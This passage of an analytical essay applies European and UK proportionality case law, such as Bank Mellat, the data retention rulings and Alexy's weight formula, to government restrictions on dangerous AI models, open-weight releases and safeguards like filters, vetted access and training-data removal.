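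The judges compared the two kinds of practice by their effect on the aim and gave little weight to their legal form. A regulator would be in Austria's position if it restricted one company's model and ignored another's that gave as much help with a biological attack. It could defend itself by pointing to a difference that affects the danger, such as the second company's checks on who its customers are, but the developer's nationality would not be enough.

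The Court also objected to how officials decided whether a new clinic was needed. Vienna had never announced how many patients per dentist it considered sufficient, and Upper Austria had asked local dentists, who were the clinic's future competitors. A regulator of AI models should therefore publish in advance which abilities it considers dangerous. It should also be wary of a rival developer's claim that a model has them, even though rivals may be among the few able to judge this.

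*Consistency and Coherence as Conditions for Justification of Member State Measures*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, finds similar demands in older cases. It discusses one reading under which a state is consistent only if it allows nothing to counteract its aim. This would be too strict for AI, because a regulator that examines one model at a time always leaves others unrestricted for a while. The Court of Justice developed the consistency requirement to review national laws that restrict trade between member states, and it tends to review the EU's own institutions less strictly, as in the hormones case. The requirement can also lead to more restrictions. Austria could have complied by requiring permits for group practices too, and an inconsistent AI regulator could become consistent by restricting more models.

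### Bank Mellat

The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), which concerned a measure against a major Iranian commercial bank. The case resembles AI misuse more closely because the government had acted against one of several similar businesses to prevent a catastrophe. Between 2006 and 2008, the UN Security Council had called on states to watch for financial dealings that could help Iran develop nuclear weapons. It asked states to be vigilant about all Iranian banks and named two for particular attention, but Bank Mellat was not one of them.

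The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 let the Treasury act where the development of nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons in a foreign country threatened British interests. It could order British financial firms to check a foreign business more carefully, monitor it, report on it or stop dealing with it. On 9 October 2009 the Treasury took the harshest of these measures and ordered firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat and an Iranian shipping line. The bank had financed a good deal of international trade through London. It estimated its lost revenue at about 25 million dollars a year, and it could not draw on 183 million euros deposited with its London subsidiary.

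The bank lost in two courts before nine Supreme Court judges heard its appeal. One of them, Lord Reed, put the four stages as questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Do the measure's effects on people's rights outweigh the importance of the aim, to the extent that the measure will contribute to it?

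Lord Reed dissented on the result, but Lord Sumption's leading judgment set out much the same questions more briefly. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) uses Lord Reed's dissent as its guide for beginners. The end of Lord Reed's fourth question matters for AI. A judge who follows it weighs the importance of stopping nuclear weapons against the bank's losses only to the extent that the measure will achieve that aim.

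Bank Mellat won by five votes to four. No one doubted that hindering Iran's weapons programme was a proper aim. The UK Supreme Court explained in its summary that the problem was the Treasury's decision to single out one bank. Ministers had told Parliament that the bank's own internal procedures were at fault. In court the Treasury dropped this claim and argued that money for the programme could pass through any bank. On that argument, comparable Iranian banks posed the same risk, yet the government left them subject only to the general sanctions and risk warnings. It could not explain why Bank Mellat needed stricter treatment. Lord Sumption concluded that the choice was arbitrary, and that the harm was out of proportion to anything the measure could contribute to its aim. The judges also held, by six votes to three, that the Treasury should have warned the bank and let it respond before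 imposing the measure.

The Treasury had acknowledged that it aimed to shut the bank out of the British financial sector. The judges instead tested the measure against the purpose of the Act. If they had accepted the Treasury's own aim, the measure would have suited it perfectly.

The four dissenters on the main question thought the Treasury deserved wide latitude on national security. They accepted that excluding one bank was rationally connected to hindering the weapons programme, and they saw good reasons for not excluding the others. They did not think it decisive that the Treasury had given Parliament a different justification. Their view has some force, since a government that has to act against everyone or no one may be unable to act at all. But it does not explain why the milder treatment of the bank's competitors would not have been enough for the bank too.

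### When other models can do the same

A regulator that restricts particular AI models, as the US government did with two in June 2026, is open to the complaint Bank Mellat made, that it had been singled out from comparable banks. A European court's response would probably depend on why the equivalent models remain unrestricted.

In *Shvidler*, the UK Supreme Court held that a government may rely on the combined effect of all its sanctions, provided that each makes "some plausible contribution". After Russia invaded Ukraine, the British government froze the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman associated with the oligarch Roman Abramovich, and detained a wealthy Russian's yacht. Both men argued that these measures had a vanishingly small chance of affecting the war. The Court of Appeal had given the example of a government that detains 100 ships. If every owner could object that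 his own ship made no difference, the government could detain none of them. The Supreme Court ruled against the yacht's owner unanimously and against Shvidler by four to one. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, called Shvidler's connections to the Russian government tenuous.

Shvidler also complained that other businessmen had not been sanctioned. The majority replied that in Bank Mellat's case the government had decided that milder measures were sufficient for comparable banks, whereas leaving a rich businessman off the sanctions list was "no response at all" and did not imply that he was harmless.

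A restriction on an AI model is therefore hard to defend if the regulator has examined an equivalent model and found its ordinary safeguards sufficient. It is much easier to defend if the regulator has not reached the other model yet or has no power over it. Some cases fall between these two. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer and decided against it. If a European government did the same and then restricted one company's paid service, the company would ask why an equally capable open-weight model was acceptable. The government could reply that it had never thought open-weight models safe and had allowed them because they benefit science.

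The comparison with sanctions fails in one respect, however. Sanctions have a cumulative effect because each rich person whose assets are frozen has a reason to be unhappy with the Russian government, whether or not others are sanctioned. But an attacker needs only one capable model. If a regulator restricts 99 of 100 equivalent models, the attacker can use the last one, so the 99 restrictions may achieve far less than detaining 99 ships.

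### Marginal risk and the value of a delay

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. It can be estimated as the difference between the harm expected if the developer releases the model and the harm expected if it does not. This difference is close to zero where attackers can easily switch to something equally good. Developers can then argue that a restriction burdens honest users without stopping any attackers. A restriction may even do harm if people switch from a hosted model with safeguards to an open-weight model whose safeguards they can remove.

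The strength of this argument depends on how soon an equivalent appears. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the dates on which open and closed models reached the same scores on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla, which favours open models, estimates a lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

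These figures describe general ability, and the lag can be longer for a particular danger. On cyber abilities, the best open-weight model trails by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A court would need the figure for the danger the government has named, and the lag in cyber ability is a poor guide to the lag in biology.

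When a model has just reached the frontier, there is usually no open-weight equivalent, and the argument that restricting it is futile depends on a prediction that one will be released. By the time the model is a year old, an equivalent probably exists. A restriction that was suitable at first can therefore become pointless within months. Under the Act used against Bank Mellat, a measure lapsed after a year. That would be too long for an AI model, and a regulator would have to review the restriction every few months.

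Even if an equivalent model is only months away, a restriction can still help by giving defenders time to repair software and companies that make DNA to order time to improve their checks on customers. The delay helps only if people use it, so a government that relies on this argument should say who will use the time and for what. Four months may be enough to fix a web browser, but it is not normally enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

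Restrictions also make misuse harder. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has, and removing their safeguards takes some skill. These obstacles will not stop a well-funded group, but they may deter a lone amateur, and if fewer people try, fewer are likely to succeed. That is another reason to state the aim narrowly, since a restriction may be suitable for keeping a weapon from amateurs but almost useless against a foreign intelligence service.

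Sometimes a restriction comes too late. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how an open-weight model turned published Firefox patches into working attacks before users had received the update. Banning a closed model for this ability alone would now achieve little.

For most new frontier models, though, a restriction should pass the suitability stage if it delays misuse or makes it harder, because that stage requires only a plausible contribution to the aim. The futility argument becomes relevant again at Lord Reed's fourth question, because a restriction that provides only a few months of partial protection justifies less harm to users than one that removes the danger.

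A developer who argues that releasing a model adds little danger because other models already offer the same capabilities must measure its benefits against those models too. If they can already do everything the new model can, its release also adds little medical benefit. The added risk and benefit can still differ, since a model can be ordinary at virology and exceptional at designing drugs.

### If every developer makes the same argument

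Suppose three companies sell models that would help an attacker equally, and a regulator orders the first to restrict its model. The company objects that attackers will use the other two. The second and third companies can make the same objection, and each would be right about its own model. If the regulator accepts the objection every time, it can never restrict any of them, even though restricting all three would remove the help, at least until someone else offered it.

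The argument also applies to successive releases. Each developer compares its new model with those already available, so each release raises the baseline for the next comparison. If ten releases in a row each add a tenth to the existing risk, the total risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level, although no single release looked important.

Rivals' models should not be treated as fixed when the same regulator could restrict them too. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded are fixed, and a developer may fairly point to them, but a regulator can still order changes to a rival's paid service. The AI Office could set one standard for a dangerous ability and send the same request to every provider whose model meets it. This would answer Bank Mellat's complaint and satisfy the demand for consistency, and no provider could then cite another's service as a reason to leave its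 own alone.

The futility argument is stronger when a company is deciding for itself whether to release a model than when it is resisting a regulator, because a company cannot restrict its competitors. Even so, the company should ask whether its competitors would release an equivalent model anyway or are waiting for someone else to go first.

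## Would a milder measure protect people equally well?

At the necessity stage, judges list the measures the state could have taken, discard those that would protect people less than the one it chose, and identify the least restrictive of the rest. If the state chose a harsher one, its measure was unnecessary.

A milder measure can be aimed at somebody else, as when the German judges suggested that Bavaria supervise medicine factories instead of turning a pharmacist away. Similarly, a government worried about AI-designed viruses could leave the models unrestricted and require companies that sell DNA to check every customer. But later German decisions add that the milder measure must not burden other people or the general public more heavily. So a developer cannot defeat a restriction merely by showing that the state could have put the burden on DNA companies instead.

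### From blanket to targeted surveillance

*Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) is a good example of strict review at this stage. In that case, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a directive that required companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where for between six months and two years. The records did not include what people said.

The Court of Justice found the directive suitable because the records gave the police extra chances to solve serious crimes, even though criminals could use anonymous channels. But the court held that even an aim as important as fighting terrorism does not by itself make a measure necessary. It then listed the limits the legislature had left out. The directive covered people without even a remote link to crime and made no exception for those bound by professional secrecy. It was not confined to any period, area or group of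 likely suspects. No court had to approve access to the records, and companies could consider cost when deciding how well to protect them.

The EU could have passed a milder law by adding any of the missing limits. But the judges never showed that a narrower law would catch as many criminals, and it probably would not, because the police seldom know in advance whose records they will need. National courts raised this problem in 2018, when they asked whether the case law might deprive the authorities of a necessary instrument, according to an Advocate General's opinion at the Court of Justice of the European Union (2021).

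In *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020), the Court kept to its position but also explained what states may do. The more a measure reveals about people who are not suspects, the more serious the threat must be to justify it.

| Data that companies must keep or collect | When a state may require it |
|---|---|
| Names and similar identity details of all users | To fight any crime |
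| Internet addresses of all users | To fight serious crime or serious threats to public security, for a limited period |
| Traffic and location data of certain groups or places | For the same aims, if the state chooses the groups or places on objective grounds and for a limited, extendable period |
| Traffic and location data of all users | Only against a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, for a limited, extendable period and with independent review |
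| Traffic and location data in real time | Only for people whom the state has valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorism, normally after independent review |

Germany had shortened its storage periods to ten weeks for traffic data and four weeks for location data, but in 2022 the Court of Justice rejected that law too, because it still covered nearly everyone. The Court has since let states use stored internet addresses against less serious crime. Robinson (2025) discusses that ruling in *A 'necessary and limited development' of the data retention case law* and asks whether the case law is dying "by a thousand cuts".

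A ban on an AI model, like blanket data retention, burdens all users although hardly any of them plan an attack. A regulator that followed the data retention cases would ask whether it could limit the restriction to certain topics, users or months. If only a complete ban would work, the regulator would need to show a serious and foreseeable threat, set a time limit and provide for independent review. A court might demand less, because those cases concerned privacy and courts are more lenient about restrictions on the freedom to conduct a business.

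The cases apply more directly to safeguards that a state orders a developer to adopt. Identity checks should be fairly easy to justify, since states may keep identity details to fight any crime. Scanning every conversation would be much harder to justify. *La Quadrature du Net* allows automated analysis of everyone's traffic data only when national security is under serious threat, and a conversation with a chatbot reveals far more than traffic data. A safeguard that places little burden on the developer can therefore seriously interfere with its users' privacy.

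### When the milder measure protects slightly less

A well-known weakness of the necessity stage is that a milder measure is seldom exactly as effective as a harsher one. If judges insist on equal effectiveness, the state nearly always wins, because the harsher measure usually achieves a little more, but if they overlook small differences, they can strike down almost anything. In *Bank Mellat*, Lord Reed repeated an American judge's remark that it takes little imagination to think of something slightly less drastic. For this reason, his third question is only whether a milder measure would "unacceptably" compromise the aim.

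German judges require a milder measure to be equally effective, at least when lives are at stake. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a night-time curfew against COVID-19. The complainants argued that limits on private gatherings would have been enough. The court replied that an alternative counts only if it is clearly as effective in every respect, and it accepted parliament's view that officials could hardly check what people did in their homes.

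The Court of Justice reached a similar result with different reasoning in *Commission v Italy* (2009). Italy banned motorcycles from towing trailers, and the European Commission argued that it would be enough to ban towing on dangerous roads. The Court held that a state need not prove that no other conceivable measure would work as well, and that it may choose a simple rule that drivers understand and police can enforce. An AI regulator could make the same argument for a simple rule over a more detailed one that its small staff could not enforce.

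Israel's Supreme Court, which applies a version of the same test, has used the balancing stage to weigh small differences between measures. In *Beit Sourik* (2004), it considered the route of a security fence that cut Palestinian villagers off from their farmland. Retired officers had proposed a route that would harm the villagers less, but the army's route offered somewhat more security, so the judges held that the army's route passed the necessity stage. At the balancing stage, they asked whether the extra security justified the extra harm, and for most of the disputed stretch they decided that it did not.

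Aharon Barak, who wrote that judgment, defends this division between necessity and balancing in his book *Proportionality* (2012). He argues that the necessity test rules out only pointless harm, and that any choice to give up some protection for more freedom should be left to the balancing stage. The South African scholar David Bilchitz (2014) would let judges consider less effective alternatives at the necessity stage, if these still achieve the aim to a real and substantial extent.

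Barak's approach suits dangerous AI better because it makes the decision-maker admit that people will bear some extra risk in return for access. It works only if judges then take balancing seriously, which the EU courts often do not. A court that insisted on equal effectiveness and then treated balancing only briefly would uphold almost any ban on a model.

### How the EU's AI officials compare tests

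*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for a different decision, namely when a regulator may require a developer to run a particular test on its model. That is separate from whether the model should be released, and a proportionate test can still show that it should not be. The article grew out of a series of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, where both lead authors work, although they wrote in a personal capacity.

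On one view, a test of an AI model is suitable if it provides at least minimal information about the risk. It should reflect real conditions, detect changes in ability, relate to a specific danger and follow sound measurement practice. A regulator learns little from a test that every model passes or every model fails.

Necessity then requires comparing burdens. A test burdens a developer by taking money, computing power and staff time, and by being intrusive, for example if outsiders need access to sensitive parts of the model. Mougan and colleagues imagine a graph with burden on one axis and effectiveness on the other. Each testing method forms a curve, because a tester can run it with few resources or thoroughly. Some points on the graph are wasteful because another test provides at least as much information with less burden. The remaining tests form what economists call a Pareto frontier,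 and each is necessary for the level of effectiveness it reaches.

At the balancing stage, the regulator chooses a point on this frontier. It should consider how dangerous the model appears, how certain that estimate is and how large the developer is. The article recommends starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive.

Its worked example concerns an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The authors compare three existing test methods:

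- HonestCyberEval is cheap and self-contained. It shows the model the sections of code that contain artificially inserted flaws. If a model fails even with this help, it is probably not dangerous in this way, but a pass proves little.
- BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more kinds of task. It can distinguish between degrees of ability, but the tester has to set up and coordinate several systems.
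- CyberGym covers the largest and most varied collection of flaws, which makes its results statistically stronger. It also appears to be the most expensive.

All three are on the frontier because each can reach a level of effectiveness that the others cannot reach as cheaply. The authors suggest that a regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and the other two only if there are signs of higher risk.

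This comparison is qualitative. The article gives no figures for what the methods cost or how much they reveal, and it describes how to measure "equally effective" as an open research problem. Where the evidence is incomplete, somebody has to judge whether the remaining difference matters. If it is negligible, the article's approach would be to treat the two tests as equal and require only the less burdensome one. That is sensible for tests, because a regulator who chose too weak a test can order a stronger one next month, but a regulator who permits too weak a safeguard may not be able to correct the mistake.

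### The ladder of release measures

The same comparison works for release decisions if the regulator first lists the options. They run roughly from mildest to strictest: refusal training, monitoring, identity checks, vetted access, removal of dangerous training data, delay and no release.

Refusal training causes honest users little trouble beyond an occasional unjustified refusal, but it offers limited protection by itself. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review, found that attacks on models were succeeding less often, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Some models hardly refuse at all. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it helped with offensive cyber tasks without refusing, according to The Decoder's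 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Monitoring uses automated filters to check requests and answers while people use the model. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures, including this one. For each of four types of risk, between 51 and 84 per cent agreed that filtering would reduce it. At least 91 per cent thought each measure technically feasible, so a regulator could seldom justify a ban by saying that nothing milder could be built. But these were opinions about effectiveness, and the survey assumed that competent regulators would supervise the measures.

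Identity checks may discourage people who fear being caught, and they help the police after an attack, but they do not reveal what a user intends. A developer does not have to impose them on everyone. The version in the survey applies to models with very high potential for misuse, or to users who produce large amounts of output.

Vetted access goes further by admitting only people or organisations that can show a legitimate purpose. It keeps out most strangers, but it also excludes honest users who have no institution to vouch for them. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, classes such limits on users as access control.

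Removing dangerous material from the training data changes the model itself, so the protection does not depend on a filter that the developer runs, which matters for open-weight models. But everyone loses the ability that was removed, including scientists and security staff who would have used it well.

A delay helps defenders and also lets the developer improve its safeguards, but the time available may be shrinking. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found recent open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

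No release protects best against misuse of the particular model, unless someone steals it, and deprives everyone of its benefits.

The order of the ladder is only approximate. Most programmers would rather use a model trained without virology data than apply for vetted access, although data removal stands higher on the ladder. Developers also combine measures so that one can block misuse that another misses. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) maps five current practices: filtering training data, further training, monitoring, access control and testing before release. A regulator should therefore compare whole packages by the residual risk each leaves. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that some developers and outside researchers had begun to explore structured ways of estimating this risk. Until such estimates are reliable, a developer and a regulator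 who disagree about whether filters are enough will both be relying partly on judgement.

### One model in two versions

A company can use several of these measures at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had a safeguard that passed requests on certain risky subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos had some safeguards lifted and went at first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies.

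Anthropic's test results suggest that the arrangement burdens most users very little. According to its technical report, Fable scored about as well as Mythos in areas where the safeguards did not intervene, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did. The safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and the affected users still got an answer, though a weaker one. Anthropic acknowledged that it had set the safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests. In a million sessions, up to 50,000 could be affected, nearly all of them from honest users, because attackers are so rare.

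Better filters can make an earlier restriction unnecessary. The consultancy IntuitionLabs reports that an update in August 2026 reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by roughly 85 per cent. If the new filter still stops as many dangerous requests, a court would find the old one unnecessary because it restricts people for no added benefit.

By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted version. This resembles the targeted measures in the data retention cases because it limits the restriction by subject and by user. A government that wanted to keep such a model from everyone would have to explain what the two-version release failed to prevent. It might answer that the filter misses too many dangerous requests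 or that the vetting is careless. The arrangement also weakens the case for giving everyone the less restricted version, since those with the best reasons to use it can apply.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot planned to publish the parameters of its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not rely on filters or vetting and removed dangerous training data instead. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability had grown as a side effect of general training, partly from security material in the data and partly from security tasks in a later stage. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

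It then measured the result on its own test, in which a model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 per cent. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removals therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

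The removals appear to burden ordinary programmers only slightly. The released model scored 65.7 per cent on a general test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. Moonshot could justify the removals without showing that they made the model harmless, because they burdened users little and made hacking somewhat harder. But they are a poor substitute for a stricter measure if the aim is to keep strong hacking tools from the public.

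Moonshot had the more modest aim of not letting open-weight models extend the limits of hacking ability. It reported that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as people checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Whether data removal was enough therefore depends on the aim, because it may have kept Kimi behind its closed rivals but could not keep the ability away from attackers.

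### Three measures compared

An invented example shows what the necessity stage can settle. A developer plans to offer a model with dangerous knowledge of viruses as a paid service. It expects a million honest users, including 20,000 biologists. Without safeguards, the model would give serious help to 100 would-be attackers a year. The regulator compares three measures.

| Measure | Attackers who still get serious help each year | Burden on honest users |
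|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for everyone | 40 | All must identify themselves, and 30,000 refuse and lose the model |
| Biology filter, with full access for vetted scientists | 10 | 5,000 biologists who do not obtain full access get weaker answers |
| No release | 1, through theft | All one million lose the model |

The regulator can discard the identity checks, because the filter protects better and burdens people less. That leaves the filter and withholding the model. Withholding the model stops nine more attackers than the filter, so the filter is not equally effective. A judge who applied the German standard would therefore find that withholding the model passes the necessity stage.

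The filter stops 90 per cent of attackers and the ban 99 per cent, so the filter leaves ten times as many attackers with help. A judge who compared only the shares stopped might consider the two measures nearly equal. Moonshot's removals similarly reduced the model's successes by about a tenth but doubled its failures, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks. For catastrophic misuse, a judge should compare how many attackers still get help, since they are the ones who can cause the harm.

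The ban survives the necessity stage, but the regulator can no longer defend it by pointing to all 99 attackers it stops, because the filter would stop all but nine of them. Whether stopping those nine justifies denying the model to nearly a million people who could use it with the filter is a question for the balancing stage. If a better filter later let only one attacker through, the ban would fail at the necessity stage and balancing would not be needed.

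### When nobody can correct the release

If the developer in this example published the parameters instead, it could not enforce the identity checks or the filter on copies that other people run. Its remaining options would be refusal training that users can undo, removing training data, delaying release, or keeping the parameters private. Offering the model only as a monitored service would then be the milder alternative to withholding it altogether.

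A regulator can compare the alternatives again every month for a monitored service, but for open weights it has to decide once, with less chance of learning later that it was wrong. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace. The danger doesn't necessarily fade when more capable models appear, because a model that can help an amateur make a virus today will be able to give the same help in ten years.

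Mougan and colleagues recommend that a regulator start with the mildest test and move to harsher ones, but a developer who might publish a model's parameters should move from strict to mild, starting with narrow access and widening it as evidence accumulates. One measure in the survey by Uuk and colleagues requires a period of monitored access before a developer publishes the parameters. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the parameters by 4 November. Twelve days is long enough to notice an obvious fault, but probably too short to discover how determined attackers would use the model.

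A monitored service is not a full replacement for open weights, however. Some scientists need to examine the parameters, and a hospital may be unable to send patients' records to an outside company. A regulator could let approved researchers study the parameters in a secure facility, but this would not help the hospital. The developer has a weaker complaint. Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator weighing the burden of a test should consider how far the developer's difficulties are "self-inflicted". By the same reasoning, a company that chooses a form of release in which most safeguards are impossible has little reason to object if the regulator finds no milder measure than keeping the parameters private.

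Open-weight releases are permanent, so the argument from irreversibility, taken to its limit, would forbid all of them. The argument is much weaker when an equally dangerous model is already in circulation. Constantin reports that an open-weight model from Moonshot's rival DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, more than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot had kept Kimi's parameters private, attackers would still have had a model that was slightly better at this task. The case for keeping parameters private is therefore strongest for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous ability.

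## How can a small chance of mass death be weighed against everyday benefits?

In the example of the model with dangerous knowledge of viruses, a ban would stop nine more attackers a year than a biology filter, but nearly a million honest users would lose the model. These effects are hard to compare because the users' loss is certain but mostly small, while an attack will probably never happen but could kill a very large number of people.

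### Alexy's rule

Under Robert Alexy's rule for balancing, the more a measure limits one right, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing right or public interest. *On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) has a judge decide first how seriously the measure limits the right, then how important the competing interest is in this case, and finally whether that importance justifies the limit. The judge grades both the limit and the competing interest as light, moderate or serious.

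Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the duty to print health warnings on cigarette packets a light interference with tobacco companies' freedom to pursue their business. The danger to smokers was serious, so the duty was obviously proportionate. A ban on all tobacco products would be a serious interference, equal in weight to the danger.

A harder case concerned the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court treated this award as a serious interference with freedom of expression, because it might make the magazine more timid in future. "Born murderer" was part of a running joke in which the magazine made up birth names for various people, including the federal president. It harmed the officer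 moderately at most, so it could not justify the award. "Cripple" humiliated him seriously. That harm was as serious as the interference with freedom of expression, and the court let that part of the award stand.

If the two sides weigh the same, the constitution permits either choice. Alexy (2014) says in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* that the state, especially the legislature, then has discretion.

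Alexy grades the competing interest by asking what would happen to it if the state did nothing. For AI models, that means counting only the risk that releasing the model would add, however terrible the attack.

Alexy presents his theory partly as a reconstruction of what German judges do. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* disputes that this reconstruction is representative, but acknowledges his influence on many high courts, particularly in Latin America.

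### The weight formula

Alexy also expresses the balance as a fraction:

W = (Ii × Wi × Ri) / (Ij × Wj × Rj)

The top line describes the right that the measure limits, and the bottom line describes the interest that it protects.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Ii | How seriously the measure limits the right | 1, 2 or 4 |
| Wi | The right's abstract weight, meaning its importance apart from the case | 1, 2 or 4 |
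| Ri | How reliable the evidence is that the measure will limit the right | 1, 1/2 or 1/4 |
| Ij | How seriously the protected interest would suffer without the measure | 1, 2 or 4 |
| Wj | The protected interest's abstract weight | 1, 2 or 4 |
| Rj | How reliable the evidence is that the measure will protect that interest | 1, 1/2 or 1/4 |
| W | The result | Above 1 the measure fails, below 1 it passes, and at exactly 1 the state may choose |

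The values for seriousness double from grade to grade because Alexy thinks a right becomes harder and harder to override as the interference grows. For reliability, 1 means certain or reliable, 1/2 means plausible, and 1/4 means only not evidently false. The numbers stand for judgements that a court has to defend in words.

A reader can also use the formula to infer a judgement that a court did not state. When the Federal Constitutional Court upheld Germany's ban on cannabis, it found the legislature's evidence no better than plausible (1/2). Even if the danger to public health was serious (4), the denominator was then at most 4 × 1/2 = 2, on Alexy's assumption that the abstract weights were equal. Since the loss of freedom was certain and the court still upheld the ban, the judges cannot have considered that loss more than moderate.

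Suppose a government restricts the release of an AI model because it might help someone make a biological weapon. The restriction limits the freedom of the developer and its users moderately (2). That freedom has the lowest abstract weight (1), and the restriction is certain to limit it (1), so the numerator is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. The loss of life would be serious (4). If we provisionally give life the same abstract weight as freedom (1) and assume the evidence is weak (1/4), the denominator is 4 × 1 × 1/4 = 1. W is therefore 2, so the restriction fails.

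But Alexy says that the right to life has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to act as one likes. If the weight of the right to life rises to 4, the denominator becomes 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4, W falls to 1/2, and the restriction passes. With a weight of 2, the two sides are equal. The result therefore depends on the abstract weight given to life, which has nothing to do with this model or this attack.

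Setting the weight of life at 4 could also stop balancing from restraining the government. If the freedom at stake has an abstract weight of 1, the top line can never exceed 4, and the bottom line, for a serious danger to life, can never fall below 4. The government could then defend any restriction, including a total ban, with any prediction of deaths that was not evidently false.

### One death and a million deaths

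A deeper fault is that the formula's scale for seriousness stops at 4, so one death and a million deaths both score 4. A judge who followed the formula would let a government limit freedom as much to prevent a single murder as to prevent a pandemic.

The formula also has no proper place for probability, which is different from reliability. Engineers may have excellent evidence that a dam has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing next year. Their evidence is reliable, so R is 1, and the formula treats the flood as if it were certain. A judge could lower R to reflect the small probability, but only to 1/4. A danger with a one in a thousand chance would then count as much as one with a one in four chance.

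Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of each possible harm by its size, then add up the results to get the expected loss. A 0.1 per cent chance of a million deaths gives an expected loss of 1,000 deaths. This figure is an average. If a thousand models each carried that risk, about one would cause a million deaths and the others would cause none.

If each attacker who gets serious help in the virus example has a one in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, the nine attackers whom only a ban would stop account for 9 × 1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 90 expected deaths a year. A regulator can compare that figure, unlike a score of 4, with the benefits lost under the ban. But the figure rises to 900 if the chance is one in 10,000 and falls to 9 if it is one in a million.

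Some people will object that a million deaths at once are more than a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths, because hospitals, food supplies and governments might collapse as well. A regulator can count much of this as further deaths and damage. If it also gives the event extra weight simply because it is a catastrophe, it has to accept more deaths on average. For example, it might give up a treatment that would save 1,500 people to avoid 1,000 expected deaths from a catastrophe.

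Expected loss also gives people an incentive to imagine enormous disasters. A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth comes to 8,000 expected deaths, eight times the figure for the 0.1 per cent danger. Nobody can observe whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion, but at one in a billion the expected deaths fall from 8,000 to eight.

### Longer scales, head counts and absolute limits

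One fix is to keep Alexy's formula but extend its scale. Alexy offers a nine-grade version that divides each of the three original grades into three. The values double with each grade, from 1 for a very trivial interference to 256 for a very serious one. His example of the worst possible mismatch is life imprisonment for throwing a cigar stub into the street, which scores 256 against 1.

A scale with nine grades hardly helps to weigh mass death, because a single death surely belongs in the top third, where the values are 64, 128 and 256. A million deaths could therefore score at most four times as much as one. Alexy thinks the scale cannot become much finer, because nobody could understand a grade such as "seriously slightly moderate". He is right about humiliation, but a court can count deaths, so it could use grades that are each worth ten times the one below. Seven such grades would cover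 everything from one death to a million.

However, a longer scale for deaths alone would make the danger outweigh the loss of freedom in nearly every case, because that loss would still score no more than 4. The remedy is to count the people who lose their freedom as well as those who die.

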